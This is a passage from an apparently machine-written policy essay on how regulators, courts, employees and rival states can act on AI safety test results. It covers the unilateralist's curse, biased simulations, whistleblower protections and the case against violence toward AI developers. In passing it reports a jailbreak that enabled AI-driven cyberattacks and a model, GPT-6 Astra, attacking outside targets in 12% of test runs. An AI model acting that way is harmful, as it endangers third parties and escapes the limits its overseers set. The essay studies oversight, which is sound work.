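where P is the probability that the plaintiff should win, and each H is the harm that side suffers if the judge wrongly rules against it. If the plaintiff's harm is 1,000 times the defendant's, any P above about 0.1% is enough. A plaintiff who alleges the end of the world could therefore win with almost no case.

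Judges avoided this choice in three rulings on the Large Hadron Collider, none of which decided whether the collider was safe. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the project. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court agreed in 2010, because the US government did not control the machine and so its conduct was not the cause of the feared harm. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that a plaintiff must explain how the experiment could cause the feared harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth. This is a sensible minimum, and a claim about AI-driven cyberattacks could easily meet it.

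The law professor Eric Johnson thought the courts could have done more. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he argued that judges who can't assess the physics can still assess the people and institutions behind it. They can ask how settled the theory is, whether the safety argument keeps changing, how likely the work is to contain a mistake, and whether the assessors had a stake in the result or were under pressure from colleagues.

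In the June case, a judge who knew nothing about cybersecurity could have noticed that Amazon invests in Anthropic and also sells cloud services, that Anthropic itself ran the comparison that cleared it, and that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months. The judge could also have asked why officials told reporters about a jailbreak when the letter cited foreign military intelligence.

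Johnson's method works well for deciding how much proof to demand but poorly for deciding who is right, because an assessor with a conflict of interest can still be correct. Almost every large project employs its own experts, and a judge who stopped the collider for that reason would have blocked a machine that has since run for years without the feared disaster.

A court could also have struck down the June order without considering the danger. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes the possible reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own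 on its answers, but finds this argument strained under existing rules. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question. An order that rests on weak legal authority is risky even when the danger is real, because a judge may cancel it when it is most needed.

### A procedure for the next result

A government that acts on a test result needs to convince others, unlike a developer that acts on its own tests, as OpenAI reportedly did when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The following steps would help a government act quickly without relying on the developer's word or its own first impression.

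1. Write the threshold beforehand. Officials should decide which results justify which measures before they know which company is involved. Otherwise they may fit the standard to a company they dislike, or look as if they did. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. This is a reasonable start, but Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which could face such orders. Agreeing on a standard takes months, though applying it takes little time. Without one, officials can spend an hour writing down which result of a second test would make them drop the matter.

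2. Get an independent rerun. A team with no ties to the developer or to whoever reported the problem should repeat the test, because the first testers may have misread their results. The cost is exposure while the model stays online. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the finding is serious, in which case an attack costing 100 units will come at some point in the next 30 days. A two-day delay then costs about 0.7 units. If a month's suspension would cost 4 units and the rerun reliably detects false alarms, it saves 3.6 units on average, so it is well worth the wait. Suspending the model during the rerun would cost only about 0.3 units if the damage grew evenly over the month. But if half the damage came on the first day, because customers left at once, it would be better to keep the model online.

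3. Run the same test on other models. This shows how much harm the order could avert and whether it treats one company unfairly. Anthropic said it had found the same abilities in other public models by the night of the shutdown, so a prepared laboratory could probably do this within a day, alongside the rerun. If every model fails, officials shouldn't conclude that all is well. They may need a measure that covers the whole industry, which takes longer to prepare.

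4. Hear the developer's reply. The developer knows its system best and may be able to fix the problem faster than officials can draft an order. It needs the actual test record, since a company can't rebut or repair a threat that nobody describes. The reply might take a day for a complicated finding, or a few hours in an emergency. The danger is that a warned developer could delete logs or move copies of the model, so officials should first order it to preserve both. If even a few hours are too long, they can act first and hold the hearing within days, as the European rules allow.

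5. Choose the least irreversible measure that is sufficient. In June, officials could have demanded a block on the reported technique, limited Fable 5's cybersecurity functions, or suspended Fable 5 while trusted defenders kept Mythos 5. The partial return on 26 June suggests that the last option was workable, although suspicions of Chinese access to Mythos may have ruled it out at first. A milder measure that turns out to be wrong does less damage. But comparing options takes time, and if the mild one fails, attackers gain the days it takes to impose a stronger one. Officials can shorten that gap by drafting both orders at once.

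6. Set an expiry date. An order that lasts "until further notice" tends to continue because nobody wants the blame for lifting it too soon. If it lapses after, say, ten days, officials have to show new evidence to renew it, and customers can plan around the date. This forces a busy team to do part of its work again in the middle of a crisis, and a developer might stall in the hope that time runs out. The order should therefore let officials extend it once if the developer withholds information.

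7. Score the prediction later. Before issuing the order, officials should write down what harm they expect, how likely it is and by when. A successful order hides whether the harm would have come, but models that stay online can serve as a comparison. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's test, were not covered by the June order. If nobody used such models for serious attacks of that kind, the jailbreak alone was probably not worth a shutdown. If attackers did use them, the order was too narrow. Writing the prediction takes a few minutes even in an emergency, but checking it may take investigators months, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

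## Who should act when judgements differ

Besides governments, a developer's employees, its board and rival states can try to restrain it, each acting on its own estimate of the danger. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, their estimates will differ, so a lot depends on whether one of them can act alone.

### The most mistaken optimist decides

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of twenty nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each nation estimates the costs and benefits for the whole world. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the Earth cools for everyone. The nation with the most favourable estimate makes the decision, and if the project was a bad idea, that estimate was too high. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take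 a step alone, the group takes harmful steps too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten actors could each stop a developer in a way that would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the step, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 40%

even though each actor is right 95% of the time.

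The problem is worse for steps that are only mildly harmful, because people misjudge them more easily. Bostrom and colleagues treat each actor's estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error. If the step does one unit of harm and errors have a standard deviation of one unit, a single actor wrongly takes it about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%.

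The unilateralist's curse applies equally to releasing an AI system. If five companies could each release a dangerous capability and four decide not to, the fifth company's choice determines whether it is released. The curse is therefore not a reason to leave developers alone.

### When everyone consults the same simulation

The 40% figure assumes that the ten actors make mistakes independently, but they may all rely on the same test or forecast. In every row of the table, each actor has about a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful step. In the middle row, half of that chance comes from a shared simulation and half from the actor's own mistakes.

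| Source of the errors | At least one actor approves | At least six of ten approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent assessments | 40% | About 3 in a million |
| Half shared, half independent | 24% | 2.5% |
| One shared simulation | 5% | 5% |

When ten actors rely on the same simulation, one of them is less likely to intervene mistakenly on its own, but if the simulation wrongly supports intervention, all ten approve it. Their agreement then adds almost no evidence that the intervention is right. Officials should find out what each adviser relied on before they count how many agree.

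### When one refusal is enough

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When an action needs everyone's agreement, one party's misjudgement can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. Similarly, if ten states must all ratify a needed pause in AI development, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has about a 40% chance of failing.

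A rule between these extremes can work much better. If a step needs approval from any two of the ten actors, the chance that a harmful one goes ahead falls from 40% to about 9%. With three approvals, it falls to about 1%, and a needed step would still almost always pass. This is a good reason to let one actor order a light, reversible measure but require a second or third approval for a drastic one. Extra approvals help only if they come from people who used different evidence.

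### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But people can still disagree after long discussion, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. Sharing can also be dangerous, for instance when the evidence includes a working jailbreak.

An actor who can't consult the others can still be more cautious. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Similarly, an actor can ask how good a step would be if everyone else who could take it had decided not to. Suppose the step is as likely to be good as bad, and each actor judges correctly 95% of the time. An actor who favours the step should be 95% sure it is good. This falls to 50% if one other actor has independently rejected the step, and to 5% if two have.

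Inaction isn't always a judgement, though. An employee's colleagues may have kept quiet because they never saw the test result or were afraid of losing their jobs. Their silence would then be very weak evidence that the result is harmless.

Bostrom and colleagues' third remedy is to leave the decision to a group or an institution while keeping one's own opinion: "comply in action, defy in thought." Actors can follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. The precedent is encouraging, although those scientists didn't have investors to satisfy.

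One difficulty is deciding who gets a vote. If three companies could release a risky system and two want to, a vote among the three leaves out everyone else who would bear the risk. It also leaves out any company that thought the technology too dangerous to develop, which makes a vote for release more likely.

A broader objection is that many advances came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that pressure to conform may once have been so strong that the curse was a useful counterweight. This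 seems right, and it means the remedy depends on the act. Where employees already have strong reasons to keep quiet, telling them to defer to the majority could make things worse.

Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions also catch many individual mistakes. He thinks the curse matters most for tail risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to fit all three descriptions.

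### What each actor can know

The actors differ in what they can find out and in who can correct them.

| Actor | Best evidence | Likely bias | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Unreleased models and internal tests, often from one team only | Towards silence, to protect pay and friendships | Colleagues, the board or a regulator |
| Board | Whatever executives report, and any test it orders | Towards reassurance, because delay costs money | Shareholders, regulators and courts |
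| Regulator | Records from several developers, if the law gives access | Towards alarm after a public failure, or reassurance about a company the government backs | Courts, legislators and the developer |
| Rival state | Intelligence and public releases | Towards alarm, for fear of losing a race | Mostly its own institutions, or other states through retaliation |

An employee often has the best early evidence, but may not know that another team has already fixed the fault. A regulator usually learns of a problem later, but can compare developers and has to defend its orders in court. It therefore makes sense for employees to raise the alarm and for regulators to decide on drastic measures. Courts and legislators can then correct the regulator's mistakes.

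This arrangement fails between states. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to national law, the nation most favourable to an initiative is likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse recurs among states. A state that overestimates a foreign developer's danger may also act on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

### Simulations made to order

Whoever commissions a simulation can influence the result without faking anything. A developer that wants reassurance can choose familiar scenarios, define misconduct narrowly and stop testing while the results look good. A campaigner who wants to cause alarm can choose scenarios that give the model a motive for harm and remove its less harmful options. A rival company gains from alarming results about its competitor and reassuring ones about itself.

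A campaigner or a developer may be able to give the wrong impression by publishing a single accurately reported result and leaving out the rest. If a campaigner tests a harmless system in 20 scenarios, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives an alarming result. If a developer puts a dangerous system through five independent tests, each of which detects the danger 80% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses it.

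A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring everyone to register their tests beforehand and hand over all the results. It can also ask the developer to look for flaws in alarming tests and the campaigner to look for flaws in reassuring ones, since each has a strong motive to find them. Results that go against the sponsor's interest deserve extra trust. For instance, OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate when it published the finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs.

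Independent auditors help, but don't remove the problem. From 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest developers to commission annual audits from auditors with no financial conflicts, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The audits also check mainly whether the company complies with the law, which is easier to establish than whether a predicted catastrophe is likely.

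### Taking the evidence to a regulator

An employee who reports a worrying test result to a regulator prompts an inquiry rather than a shutdown. Armstrong describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later stages of development exist to find such dangers. A regulator that can rerun the test provides a similar check.

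If ten employees each have an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. But if the regulator's inquiry exposes nine out of ten false alarms, the chance of a mistaken order is only about 4%. When the danger is real, it helps that many people can report it. Even if each of the ten has only a 20% chance of speaking up, there is an 89% chance that someone will.

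Publishing the evidence is riskier because nobody can take it back. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published their findings, arguing that nuclear secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny. Any government that wanted such a bomb could read the article. An AI researcher who published a dangerous jailbreak to embarrass a developer would create a similar problem. A regulator could test the jailbreak in private.

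If the report includes the full test record, the regulator can check for itself whether the employee has misread the result.

Employees may lose a great deal by speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

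California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, in effect since January 2026, lets "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks sue a developer that retaliates against them (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once an employee shows that a violation is more likely than not, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. This burden of proof matters because an employer can nearly always offer another explanation for a dismissal.

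According to Sayidali and colleagues, the California law protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the July attack on Hugging Face might have struggled to show a danger on that scale. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. Illinois and Connecticut have passed their own protections.

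No federal law specifically protects AI employees who give such warnings. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees, and protections for private workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the developer has broken no law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

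The bill's standard seems to suit evidence from simulations. A record of a model repeatedly attacking outside targets describes a specific danger, while a general fear of superintelligence probably doesn't. Courts would still have to decide when a model's conduct in a simulation shows a substantial danger to real people.

### When the predicted loss seems to justify anything

If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold formula seems to justify almost any act. Suppose someone believes that attacking a developer would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected eight million lives saved, and a violent crime can look like a small harm by comparison. The person may be sincere, so replying that violence is illegal isn't enough.

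The first problem with the calculation is that nobody has checked the estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk. If the attack instead raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by making developers more secretive, it would cause eight million deaths on average. A huge possible loss increases the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from being right. Officials who get the estimate wrong may have to defend it to a court, a legislature and the developer's own experts before they do lasting damage, while someone acting alone faces no such check.

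The unilateralist's curse is also strongest here, because so many people could act. If 100,000 people fear an AI catastrophe and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly deciding that violence would help, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Nearly everyone who shares the fear rejects violence, which is strong evidence that anyone who decides it would help is mistaken.

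Killing someone is irreversible, unlike a suspension, which a court can lift. The victim gets no hearing, and the harm to them is certain while the benefit is a guess. Many people would say that no calculation gives a private person the right to kill. Even someone who judges acts only by their consequences has to consider what would happen if others followed the same rule. A person convinced that AI will soon cure fatal diseases could use the same kind of calculation to justify attacking the regulators who delay it.

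An attack would also probably not prevent the catastrophe. Stopping one company may achieve little if its rivals continue, and harming one executive or damaging one building would usually achieve even less. The company could replace the executive or repair the building, and its researchers would still know how to build the system.

Violence can also make it harder to restrain a developer lawfully. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a man with attempted murder over an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which nobody was injured; the man had allegedly written about humanity's "impending extinction", according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman's attacker aimed to kill him and had a hit list* reports serious questions after the attack about whether public debate over AI was inspiring violence. Such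 questions put peaceful critics on the defensive. A company that fears attacks also has a reason to reveal less about its work, and may treat an outspoken employee as a security threat.

Ellsberg's leak is a poor precedent for violence, even for people who think he was right to break the rules. He released documents that the public could read and judge, and left the decision about the war to others, whereas an attacker imposes a private conclusion on everyone and gives them nothing to check.

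People who fear an AI catastrophe are responding to a disputed forecast, and they can still sue, testify, strike, vote or take their evidence to a regulator. If one regulator ignores them, that doesn't make their estimate more reliable, and they can go to another agency or a legislator. Their situation therefore differs from armed resistance to a murderous dictatorship, which some people might compare to an attack on an AI developer. Those resisters were responding to killings that had already happened, under rulers who had shut them out of courts and parliaments.
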